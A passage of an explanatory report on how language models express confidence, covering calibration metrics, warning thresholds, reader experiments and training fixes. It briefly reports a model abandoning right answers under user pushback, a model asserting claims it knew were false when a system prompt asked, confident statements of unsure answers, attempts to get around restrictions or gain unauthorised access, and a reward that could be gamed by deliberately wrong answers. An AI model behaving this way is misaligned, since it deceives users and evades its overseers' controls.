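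On TriviaQA, agreement among five sampled answers separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of .749 compared with .529. Pandey and colleagues then had the model abstain when its samples disagreed. On 103 factual questions, this reduced confident errors from 59 to 5 (by 92%), but it also reduced right answers from 44 to 24 (by 45%). The value of this tradeoff depends on how often the product is wrong.

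### False alarms in one million answers

Suppose a product puts a warning on doubtful answers, and it flags half of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. It flags only the wrong answer in .5 × .9 = .45 of all pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Another .5 × .1 + .5 × .9 = .50 of pairs are ties, which count half, so the AUROC is .45 + .25 = .70.

That figure stays the same whatever the product's error rate, but the experience of its users does not. Here is what the warning does to one million answers:

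| | 5% of answers wrong | 40% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 50,000 | 400,000 |
| Wrong answers with a warning | 25,000 | 200,000 |
| Right answers with a warning | 95,000 | 60,000 |
| Share of warnings that are false alarms | 79% | 23% |
| Errors that pass without a warning | 25,000 | 200,000 |
| Error rate among answers without a warning | 2.8% | 27% |

In general, if a share $e$ of answers is wrong and the warning flags a share $h$ of wrong answers and a share $f$ of right ones, the share of warnings that are false alarms is

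$$\frac{f\,(1-e)}{f\,(1-e) + h\,e}.$$

As a model improves, its error rate $e$ falls and a larger share of the warnings is false, even if the confidence score ranks answers as well as before. At an error rate of 5%, a warning that catches half of the errors can flag only 2.6% of right answers if half of the warnings are to be justified.

A warning can be useful even when most of the answers it flags are correct. The reader from the first section, for whom an error is as bad as ten checks, should check any answer with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. In the product with few errors, 21% of the flagged answers and 2.8% of the others are wrong, so the reader should check the flagged answers and rely on the rest. This takes 120,000 checks and leaves 25,000 errors, which together are as bad as 370,000 checks. Relying on every answer would be as bad as 500,000 checks, and checking every answer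 would take a million.

In the product with many errors, even the answers without a warning are wrong 27% of the time, so the same reader should check every answer and the warning makes no difference to what they check. The argument's weakness is that it assumes people will keep checking flagged answers after finding that four out of five were correct.

An overall error rate can also hide large differences between topics. Suppose 900,000 of the million answers are on ordinary topics, where 2% are wrong, and 100,000 are on a difficult topic, where 32% are wrong. The overall error rate is still 5%. If the warning flags the same share of wrong answers and the same share of correct answers on both, 91% of warnings on ordinary topics are false alarms, compared with 30% on the difficult topic. Of the difficult answers that carry no warning, 21% are wrong, so a reader who relies on the product's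 overall 95% accuracy will trust them far too much. The problem is worse for common misconceptions, where the warning is also likely to catch a smaller share of errors.

### Why a threshold set under one prompt fails under another

The warning in the example needs a threshold, and a team would normally choose it by grading answers to test questions. Suppose the confidence scores in that test looked like this:

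| Confidence | Share of right answers | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| .90 | 60% | 20% |
| .75 | 30% | 30% |
| .60 | 10% | 50% |

Suppose a team flags every answer with a confidence score below .70, which flags half of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. The team then rewrites the system prompt, and every score shifts by .10 in the same direction. If 5% of answers are wrong, keeping the threshold at .70 now has very different effects across a million answers.

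| Change in every score | Right answers flagged | Wrong answers flagged | Warnings | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 50% | 120,000 | 25,000 |
| .10 lower | 40% | 80% | 420,000 | 10,000 |
| .10 higher | 0% | 0% | 0 | 50,000 |

The order of the answers hasn't changed, so the AUROC of the scores is .76 in all three rows. A team that monitored only AUROC would not notice that its warnings had stopped.

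A change of .10 is realistic, since stated confidence typically varied by about that much across prompts in *Calibration Is Not Enough*. Kim and Kang's comparison of scoring contexts showed that token confidence can change much more. Real changes in a prompt also move some scores more than others, which can change how the answers rank, and a new threshold can't correct the ranking.

A product could instead flag a fixed share of its answers, such as the 12% with the lowest confidence. This would still work if every score shifted by the same amount. It would fail if users began to ask harder questions, because the product would still flag only 12% of its answers even if 40% were wrong. It is safer to keep a set of graded questions from the product's own topics and rerun it whenever the prompt or the model changes.

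### How confidence moves over a conversation

Even if the system prompt stays the same, the context changes every time a user writes another message. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) measured how this affects four confidence scores. Each conversation began with a short factual question. The user's second message asked for the answer again, agreed with it, or rejected it in favour of either a plausible wrong answer or the right one.

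The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on 200 TriviaQA questions. The model's first answer was correct on 59.5% of them. The last four columns give the average change in each score between the two answers. Tran trained the probe on the first answers and left it unchanged after that.

| Second message | Accuracy afterwards | Stated confidence | Token confidence | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
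| Asks again | 57.0% | −.10 | +.14 | +.15 | +.01 |
| Agrees | 56.5% | −.10 | +.14 | +.15 | .00 |
| Supplies a wrong answer | 44.5% | −.17 | +.02 | −.03 | −.26 |
| Supplies the right answer | 84.5% | −.15 | +.09 | +.17 | .00 |

When the user asked again, accuracy barely changed, but stated confidence fell and token confidence rose. A warning threshold set on first answers would therefore tend to produce more warnings on second answers if it used stated confidence, and fewer if it used token confidence. When the user supplied the right answer, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points while stated confidence fell.

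After the user supplied a wrong answer, the scores also differed in how well they ranked the model's replies:

| Score | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | .564 | .729 | .497 | .375 |
| Token confidence | .852 | .630 | .230 | .411 |
| Probe | .848 | .649 | .118 | .260 |
| P(True) | .852 | .862 | .220 | .203 |

Token confidence went from one of the best scores to the worst, probably because a model can assign high probability to words the user has written, whether or not they are true. P(True) kept its ranking ability. Stated confidence had a lower ECE, but this isn't a useful improvement. Mean stated confidence was .28 when accuracy was .59 and .10 when accuracy was .44, so the model was underconfident by about .3 both times.

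Among the models whose stated confidence Tran could measure reliably, stated confidence fell after every kind of message only in Qwen2.5-7B, and in Phi-4 it rose after every kind. Token confidence rose after a repeated request in three of four other models, and P(True) stayed within .03 of its first value in all four. P(True) therefore looks like the most promising of these scores for conversations, though the evidence comes only from small open models that gave short answers to scripted messages.

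The same experiment suggests that users can't easily find errors by pushing back. When the second message was only "I think that's wrong", Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 71 of its 119 right answers and corrected 12 of its 81 wrong ones. Asking again corrected 2 of those 81 by the fifth turn, and asking in a fresh chat corrected none. Right and wrong answers both persisted when the question was repeated, and a user may trust a wrong answer more after seeing the model repeat it.

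Tran also let the model abstain if it wasn't confident. It abstained on 94% of the questions it had kept getting wrong and 62% of those it had kept getting right. As a warning of wrong answers, abstention has an AUROC of .66. In the product with a 5% error rate, abstaining would withhold 589,000 right answers to stop 47,000 wrong ones.

### What readers learn from the wording

A confidence score that ranks answers well doesn't help readers who never see it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of a model's confidence reaches its readers. In the main experiments, 301 participants saw questions along with a model's answers and explanations, then estimated the probability that each answer was right.

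| Model and questions | AUROC of the model's own confidence | AUROC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, MMLU | .751 | .589 |
| PaLM 2, MMLU | .746 | .602 |
| GPT-4o, TriviaQA | .781 | .592 |

The model's own confidence was measured by token confidence over the answer options on MMLU and by P(True) on TriviaQA. Readers also had a higher ECE than the models. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because they overestimated how often the models were right.

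The size of the AUROC gap is less certain than its existence. As written, Steyvers and colleagues' formula gives no credit when a right answer and a wrong one receive the same confidence. People tend to give round numbers, so they probably produce more of these ties than a model's probabilities do. If a fifth of a reader's pairs tied, giving ties half credit would raise an AUROC of .59 to .69. The experiments also used questions that spread the models' confidence fairly evenly, and the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. An ordinary mix of questions would produce fewer doubtful answers.

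In another experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanation and whether it began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Readers trusted answers more when the wording was more certain. They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Average AUROC was .54 for long explanations and .57 for replies that gave only the answer and the level of certainty. A product that makes its replies longer could therefore increase trust without becoming more accurate.

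Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a product that hedges in line with the model's confidence by keeping only the collected responses in which the hedge matched the model's own score. Readers' calibration and AUROC both improved. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also had to choose an answer themselves, and their accuracy did not improve. The hedges helped them identify doubtful answers but not find better ones, and most participants had no specialist knowledge. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the answers they rejected.

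Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, did find an effect on accuracy. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis. The 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source. Some also saw replies from a fictional AI search engine, adapted from real replies by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. The replies were right on four of the eight questions. In two of the groups, half of the replies, chosen at random, opened with a hedge.

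| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly | Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | Intention to use the AI (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.95 | 3.25 |
| AI with first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but...") | 74.8% | 72.8% | 3.66 | 2.91 |
| AI with impersonal hedges ("It's not clear, but...") | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.80 | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | Not applicable | Not applicable |

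First-person hedges lowered trust by both measures in the table and raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points. The differences between impersonal hedges and no hedges were not statistically significant. Neither kind of hedge changed how capable or honest participants thought the system was.

The hedges probably improved accuracy by making people more careful. They appeared equally often on right and wrong replies, so they couldn't have helped people tell which were right. Participants were less likely to say they had relied on the AI's answer when it was hedged, and in the first-person group they were more likely to search the internet. Being able to search may explain why accuracy improved in this experiment but not in the one by Steyvers and colleagues, although the two also differed in other ways.

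People who had no AI did best, but the AI was wrong half the time by design. An exploratory analysis gives a better idea of when access helps. When the AI was right, access raised accuracy from 77.9% to 88.5%. When it was wrong, access lowered accuracy from 64.7% to 33.0%. If those effects stayed the same at other error rates, the AI would help overall only if it was right on more than

$$\frac{31.7}{31.7 + 10.6} \approx 75\%$$

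of the questions. Many current products would probably exceed that on ordinary questions, but fewer would on questions as hard as these.

A similar calculation shows why a product shouldn't hedge at random. In the first-person group, a hedge on a wrong reply raised accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0%, while a hedge on a right reply lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2%. By these figures, hedging helps if the reply has more than about a 26% chance of being wrong. At an error rate of 5%, hedging every reply would lower accuracy overall. The threshold is very uncertain because the differences are small and come from an exploratory analysis.

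Readers also interpret the same hedge differently depending on the subject. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, review research on how people communicate doubt to each other. Interpretations of "possible" range from 17% to 89%, averaging about 42%. People take it to mean a higher probability for deafness than for insomnia, even if both are equally common. A health product that uses the same hedges for every condition could therefore convey different levels of risk with the same word.

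### Confident errors and abstention in current products

Ulmer and colleagues describe a March 2025 test in which the *Columbia Journalism Review* gave live chatbots an excerpt from a news article and asked for details such as its headline, publisher and date. ChatGPT was wrong on 67% of the prompts, hedged in 7.5% of its replies and never declined to answer. Even if every hedge was on a wrong answer, about 89% of the wrong answers had none. Identifying an article from an excerpt is an unusually hard task, and OpenAI has since replaced the models behind ChatGPT, so these rates are weak evidence about current use.

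Developers report more recent results in system cards, documents that describe how they tested a model. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model abstained less often than Mythos 5 when asked factual questions without access to sources. Mythos 5.1 gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. A test that counted only right answers would rank it higher, as in the earlier comparison of a model that guesses with one that abstains.

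The same card reports that Mythos 5.1 more often followed system prompts to assert claims it knew were false, if it judged the claims fairly harmless. A product's system prompt can therefore affect whether answers are true, as well as the confidence scores. The card describes the previous version, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor on November 9.

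Results for other Claude models are mixed. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinated markedly less than Sonnet 4.6. But in tests of Claude Opus 5, it also found a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. This is a failure of faithful calibration that a reader could not detect from the wording.

These findings don't show how the latest GPT and Gemini models behave. The closest evidence for a recent GPT model is the overconfidence of GPT-5.6-sol described earlier. That was measured from confidence scores the model stated in a test, so it doesn't show how often the model hedges or abstains in ordinary chats.

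### Which causes have evidence from real use

The audit of Apple's model and the *Columbia Journalism Review* test measured confident errors in products that were publicly available at the time. Researchers chose the questions in both tests, so the results don't show how often ordinary users encounter such errors. For example, Apple's model gave confident answers to questions with false premises, but the share of users' questions that contain a false premise is unknown.

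The evidence for the other causes is less direct. Kim and Kang's experiment and the rewording tests showed that prompts change confidence scores, but they did not compare a product before and after a change to its system prompt. Tran's conversations followed a script. The readers in both experiments were real people, but they answered assigned questions with little at stake, and a person with a worrying symptom may treat a hedge differently. The evidence on training and benchmark incentives is even less direct, because it consists of experiments with reward models and arguments about how developers choose models. The false-alarm calculation is arithmetic and applies to any product, but it requires the product's error rate, which only that product's own records can supply.

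Developers could measure many aspects of calibration in their deployed products. Anthropic already monitors its models in internal use, and reports that Opus 5 tried to get around restrictions or gain unauthorised access in fewer than 0.01% of monitored replies. Factual errors are harder to monitor, because someone has to check whether each answer is true. A developer would need to draw a random sample of real answers with users' permission, grade them without looking at the confidence scores, and record each answer's prompt version, topic and position in the conversation.

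The sample has to be large if errors are rare. At an error rate of 5%, 1,000 graded answers contain about 50 errors. If half of those errors carried a warning, the 95% margin of error on that share would be about 14 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would take roughly 7,700 graded answers, and each topic or prompt version estimated separately would need about that many.

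## Choosing a way to improve the confidence a model reports

The graded sample a developer collects to measure calibration is also the starting point for improving it. Methods differ in how much access to the model they require and in whether they only rescale the confidence scores or help separate right answers from wrong ones.

| Remedy | Access needed | Extra cost per answer | Can it improve AUROC? |
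|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling | Confidence scores | Almost none | Usually not |
| Longer reasoning | The prompt | Hundreds of tokens or more | Yes |
| Rewriting with hedges | The answer's text | A rewrite, and often several sampled answers | Only if it uses a better score |
| Training | The model's weights | Almost none after training | Yes |

Each remedy needs to be tested on questions that were not used to fit it. One test set should cover the same topics as the fitting data, and another should cover topics missing from that data, such as common misconceptions.

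### Rescaling the scores

Temperature scaling, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* popularised in 2017, corrects overconfidence with a single number, the temperature $T$. For a confidence score $c$, the corrected score $c'$ satisfies

$$\ln\frac{c'}{1-c'} = \frac{1}{T}\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

A researcher tries different temperatures on graded answers and keeps the one that makes the observed grades most probable.

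In the ten-answer example from the first section, a temperature of 5 changes the scores .95, .90 and .80 to .64, .61 and .57. ECE falls from .30 to .01, but AUROC stays at .625 because it depends only on the order of the scores, which temperature scaling doesn't change. Users see confidence scores that better match the model's accuracy, but the four errors are no easier to find.

Temperature scaling also can't move a score across .5. If a model is right 40% of the time and gives every answer a confidence above 50%, its corrected scores will still be too high. Platt scaling avoids this by multiplying the right-hand logarithm by a fitted weight and adding a fitted constant. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on five open models and three question sets, including TruthfulQA, using a version of ECE that treats each confidence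 score as a spread of values. When confidence was based on agreement among sampled answers, this ECE fell from .267 to .080 with temperature scaling and to .060 with Platt scaling.

Mapping a model's phrases to their observed accuracy can change how its answers rank by confidence. If answers marked "likely" are right more often than those marked "very likely", the map swaps the two, and AUROC may improve. For GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, though, fitted values cut ECE without improving the ranking. Accuracy estimates for rare phrases are also imprecise. If the model used a phrase 20 times and was right 12 times, the estimate of 60% has a standard error of 11 percentage points.

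### Letting the model reason first

A better ranking requires more information about each answer, and the model's own reasoning can supply some. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, tested this with a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek on 270 questions, mostly factual or mathematical. They gave the model a fixed number of tokens for reasoning and, if it stopped early, added the word "Wait" to make it continue. The model then gave an answer and its confidence as a percentage. For comparison, they sampled ten answers without reasoning and calculated their semantic entropy.

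| Method | Tokens per question | Accuracy, facts | AUROC, facts | Accuracy, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no reasoning | 15 | 51% | .66 | 27% | .59 |
| Stated confidence after reasoning | 223 | 53% | .84 | 56% | .73 |
| Semantic entropy of ten answers | 218 | 47% | .89 | 25% | .86 |

On the factual questions, reasoning hardly changed accuracy but made stated confidence a much better indicator of which answers were wrong. With longer reasoning, AUROC over all 270 questions rose from .56 to .88. A likely explanation is that the model becomes less confident when it comes across other plausible answers while reasoning. A second model that read only the reasoning could largely reproduce the first model's confidence.

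Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no hidden estimate of its own reliability to report and has to explore alternatives first. This is probably too strong, since Miao and Ungar's probes predicted accuracy from other models' activations before those models had written anything. Either way, the model should reason before it states its confidence, because the DeepSeek model's stated confidence was a poor guide without reasoning.

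Even with a reasoning budget of 100 to 500 tokens, mean confidence was about 95% on right answers and about 80% on wrong ones, so the scores still need rescaling afterwards. The experiment also didn't include TruthfulQA, where reasoning can help only if it brings up the true answer as well as the myth. To check whether reasoning helps, a developer can run the same unseen questions with short and long reasoning and compare accuracy, ECE, AUROC and cost.

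### Turning a score into a hedge

Rescaling corrects a number that users may never see. Yeh and colleagues' method carries the corrected number into the wording of the answer:

1. Sample 20 answers, group them by meaning, and take the first answer from the largest group.
2. Calculate a confidence score, for example from the share of answers in that group, and correct it with Platt scaling.
3. Look up the score in a list of hedges. To build the list, a model put each hedge into neutral sentences, and three other models rated how confident the results sounded.
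4. Give the five closest hedges to a language model, which rewrites the answer to match.

They fitted the correction on the first 30% of each question set and tested it on the rest. The table shows their version of ECE on TruthfulQA, measured from the wording of the answers. For the rewritten versions, they used sampling agreement as the confidence score.

| Model | Original answer | Prompt that asks for hedges | Rewritten answer |
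|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | .374 | .350 | .238 |
| Gemma 4 31B | .209 | .204 | .096 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .427 | .394 | .254 |
| gpt-oss-20b | .392 | .375 | .179 |
| Qwen3 8B | .442 | .413 | .247 |

The rewritten answers were better calibrated in all five models, while asking for hedges made little difference. Average AUROC rose from .610 to .664. That gain came from the extra samples, because AUROC fell back to .600 when the rewrite relied on the confidence already expressed in the original wording.

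Turning numbers into words loses some calibration. Averaged over all three question sets, ECE was .06 for the corrected agreement scores but about .15 for the rewritten answers. The test also somewhat favors the method, because the same three models rated both the hedges in the list and the finished answers. The models' ratings correlate with people's at about .85, but Yeh and colleagues did not test whether the rewritten answers help readers.

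Yeh and colleagues also tested how well the correction transfers to new topics. On TruthfulQA, the correction cut ECE by 45% when fitted on TruthfulQA itself, by 50% when fitted on a reading comprehension set, and by only 34% when fitted on MMLU. The agreement scores were too high by .33 on both TruthfulQA and the reading set, but by .18 on MMLU. A correction therefore seems to transfer well when the model is about equally overconfident on both sets. A developer can't know whether this is the case without grading some answers on the new topic.

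### Training with a scoring rule

A developer who can change the model's weights can train it to report better-calibrated confidence. The Brier score suits this purpose because it is a proper scoring rule, so the model gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it actually assigns to its answer being correct. The training data needs only a grade for each answer, not a target probability.

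Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, adapted the Brier score to models that write their confidence as a number. Let $q_i$ be the probability that the model writes $i$ as its percentage after answering, and let $y$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training penalty is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i\left(y - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2.$$

After a wrong answer, writing 90 gives a loss of .81 and writing 30 gives a loss of .09, so training shifts probability toward lower numbers. After a right answer, training shifts probability toward higher numbers. If the model is right on 70% of similar questions, the expected loss from writing $i$ is $(i/100 - .7)^2 + .21$, which is lowest when the model always writes 70.

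Li and colleagues trained three open models on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions that usually require combining several facts. Training took about four minutes on four GPUs. They then tested the models on HotpotQA and on four question sets that were not used in training. These are the results for TruthfulQA:

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
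|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | .377 | .196 | .543 | .574 | 37.3% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | .479 | .348 | .652 | .693 | 41.5% | 42.8% |
| Ministral 8B | .575 | .272 | .554 | .691 | 37.8% | 43.2% |

Training improved the scale and also the ranking, which temperature scaling cannot improve. The models were still poorly calibrated on misconceptions, especially compared with Llama's ECE of .041 on new HotpotQA questions. Accuracy also fell in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and question set, by up to 5.7 percentage points.

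The choice of training questions affects calibration. When Li and colleagues trained Llama on school mathematics instead, its ECE on HotpotQA was .231. A classifier that uses Llama's final activations needs less compute, leaves the model unchanged, and came close to full training. It averaged an ECE of .131 and an AUROC of .656 over the five sets, compared with .108 and .674 for the trained model.

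Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used reinforcement learning to train the answer and the confidence together. The reward for an answer with confidence $c$ was

$$y - (y-c)^2.$$

The first term is essential because, under the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving wrong answers on purpose and reporting zero confidence in them. The paper's main text gives a simpler reward, $c$ for a right answer and $-c$ for a wrong one, but this reward would push confidence toward 0 or 1. The paper's comparison of rewards lists the Brier version as the final design.

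The results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, on 500 questions from each set, were:

| Question set | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after | Confident errors before | Confident errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 35.7% | 35.6% | .459 | .085 | 92.2% | 4.0% |
| MuSiQue | 12.1% | 14.4% | .543 | .089 | 84.6% | 0.0% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 22.4% | 28.0% | .407 | .164 | 84.8% | 13.3% |
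| Natural Questions | 46.5% | 48.2% | .367 | .033 | 96.3% | 0.4% |
| TriviaQA | 63.9% | 68.4% | .242 | .211 | 94.4% | 0.6% |

Accuracy stayed the same or improved. The last two columns show the share of wrong answers with a confidence above a cutoff. Guo and colleagues give the cutoff as 50%, but their other results suggest that it was 70%. Across all five sets, 3.9% of the trained model's wrong answers had a confidence above 70%, and another 31% fell between 50% and 70%. With a cutoff of 50%, the share on HotpotQA appears to have fallen from 95.3% to 29.2%, which is still a large improvement.

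The TriviaQA results show that training can overcorrect. After training, the model's mean confidence was 0.545 on right answers and 0.329 on wrong ones, or about 0.48 overall, while its accuracy was 68%. Training had made an overconfident model underconfident on these easier questions, so ECE barely changed.

Lowering every score also reduces confident errors. In a separate test on 1,000 questions, temperature scaling left no wrong answers with confidence above 70%, compared with 3.2% after training, but its ECE was .185, compared with .036 for training. Stronger evidence for training is that the correlation between the model's confidence and its success rate on a question rose from .18 to .52. Two other versions learned to copy confidence labels that the researchers derived from graded answers. Their ECEs were .204 and .226, and their accuracy fell by about 3 to 4 percentage points.

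Guo and colleagues also trained a model to insert a marker during its reasoning whenever it was unsure of a fact. Their averages imply that training raised the share of answers with a marker from 46% to 82% among wrong answers and from 3% to 36% among right ones. The marker's AUROC for detecting wrong answers therefore rose only from about .71 to .73. Training mostly made the model use the marker more often, which is useful if missing an error is much worse than a false alarm.

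### Whether to abstain or hedge

Even with better confidence scores, developers must decide what a model should do when it is unsure. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that it should usually answer with an honest hedge. They suspect that models cannot fully distinguish their correct answers from their errors. If so, a model that abstains whenever it might be wrong must withhold many correct answers.

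They simulate a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of questions wrong and has an AUROC of .71. To bring its error rate down to 5%, it has to withhold 52% of its right answers. With an AUROC of .85, the top of the range they found for realistic factual questions, it still has to withhold about 28%. That share falls below 5% only when AUROC reaches about .95.

If a model gets 60% of a group of answers right but can't separate them from the wrong ones, abstaining discards the whole group, while hedging keeps the right answers available and signals that each answer could be wrong. Yona and colleagues would count only confident errors as hallucinations, and they consider faithful hedging an easier goal than removing every error.

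The training results partly support the argument. ConfTuner raised average AUROC over the five question sets from .52–.62 to .67–.69, so training can improve discrimination, but the results are still far from .95. The models were small and trained on only 2,000 examples, so these results don't show where the limit lies. On TriviaQA, the stated confidence of the two newer models tested already came close to .95, though they made very few errors. The limit may therefore be looser for strong models on ordinary questions than the simulation suggests.

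Another objection is that models contain a better signal of truth that current methods fail to extract. Yona and colleagues reply that this assumes a single signal works for the whole range of rare facts, and they doubt such a signal exists. Results from Cho and colleagues are consistent with that doubt. The probes they trained on TruthfulQA did well on its reference answers but poorly on other question sets.

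Misconceptions are harder to handle by hedging. The argument for hedging is mainly about rare facts, where a model's answers tend to vary. A model that always repeats a myth is making what Yona and colleagues call an "honest mistake", an error made with real confidence, and they say only better knowledge can fix those.

Hedged errors can also do harm. In Kim and colleagues' medical experiment, people who saw a wrong reply with a first-person hedge still did worse than people without AI. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that users may prefer decisive answers, and suggest attaching hedges to particular details, such as a date or a line of code. Hedging is a sensible default when readers can check an answer and errors would do little harm, but abstaining is safer when a wrong answer could cause serious harm or when software will act on it automatically.

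A product with a search tool can also look up answers the model is unsure of. Guo and colleagues trained a model that searched on 48% of questions and gave exactly the right answer to 41.6%, compared with 28.4% for a baseline that searched every time. Part of that difference may come from the model's training rather than from better decisions about when to search.

### What to try first

If the provider hides token probabilities, the first step is to ask for confidence after the model has reasoned and answered, then map the numbers or phrases to observed accuracy. If the confidence still ranks answers poorly, the next step is to sample a second answer and combine the stated confidence with whether the two answers agree. Presenting the answer as the user's may reduce overconfidence, and MetaFaith prompts may improve the hedges in ordinary replies. A small open model can also learn to rate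 a closed model's answers. Li and colleagues did this for GPT-4o and cut ECE on TruthfulQA from .313 to .156, although AUROC hardly changed (.603 to .604).

A team with access to token probabilities can compare token confidence, P(True) and stated confidence on the same answers, using the product's real prompt. It can then apply Platt scaling to the score with the best AUROC on unseen questions. If none of the scores reliably ranks misconceptions below correct answers, rescaling won't help, and the money is better spent on sampling, search or human checks for those topics.

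A developer who can retrain the model should first try a probe on its activations, which takes less compute than training and can't reduce accuracy. Activation steering can change the number a model reports, but it requires a separate estimate of what that number should be. If the probe isn't good enough, the developer can train the model with a Brier-based reward on a mix of easy questions, hard questions and misconceptions from the product's own topics. The developer should keep the new version only if its reported confidence ranks answers better on unseen topics and any loss of accuracy doesn't outweigh that gain, and should then refit any rescaling.
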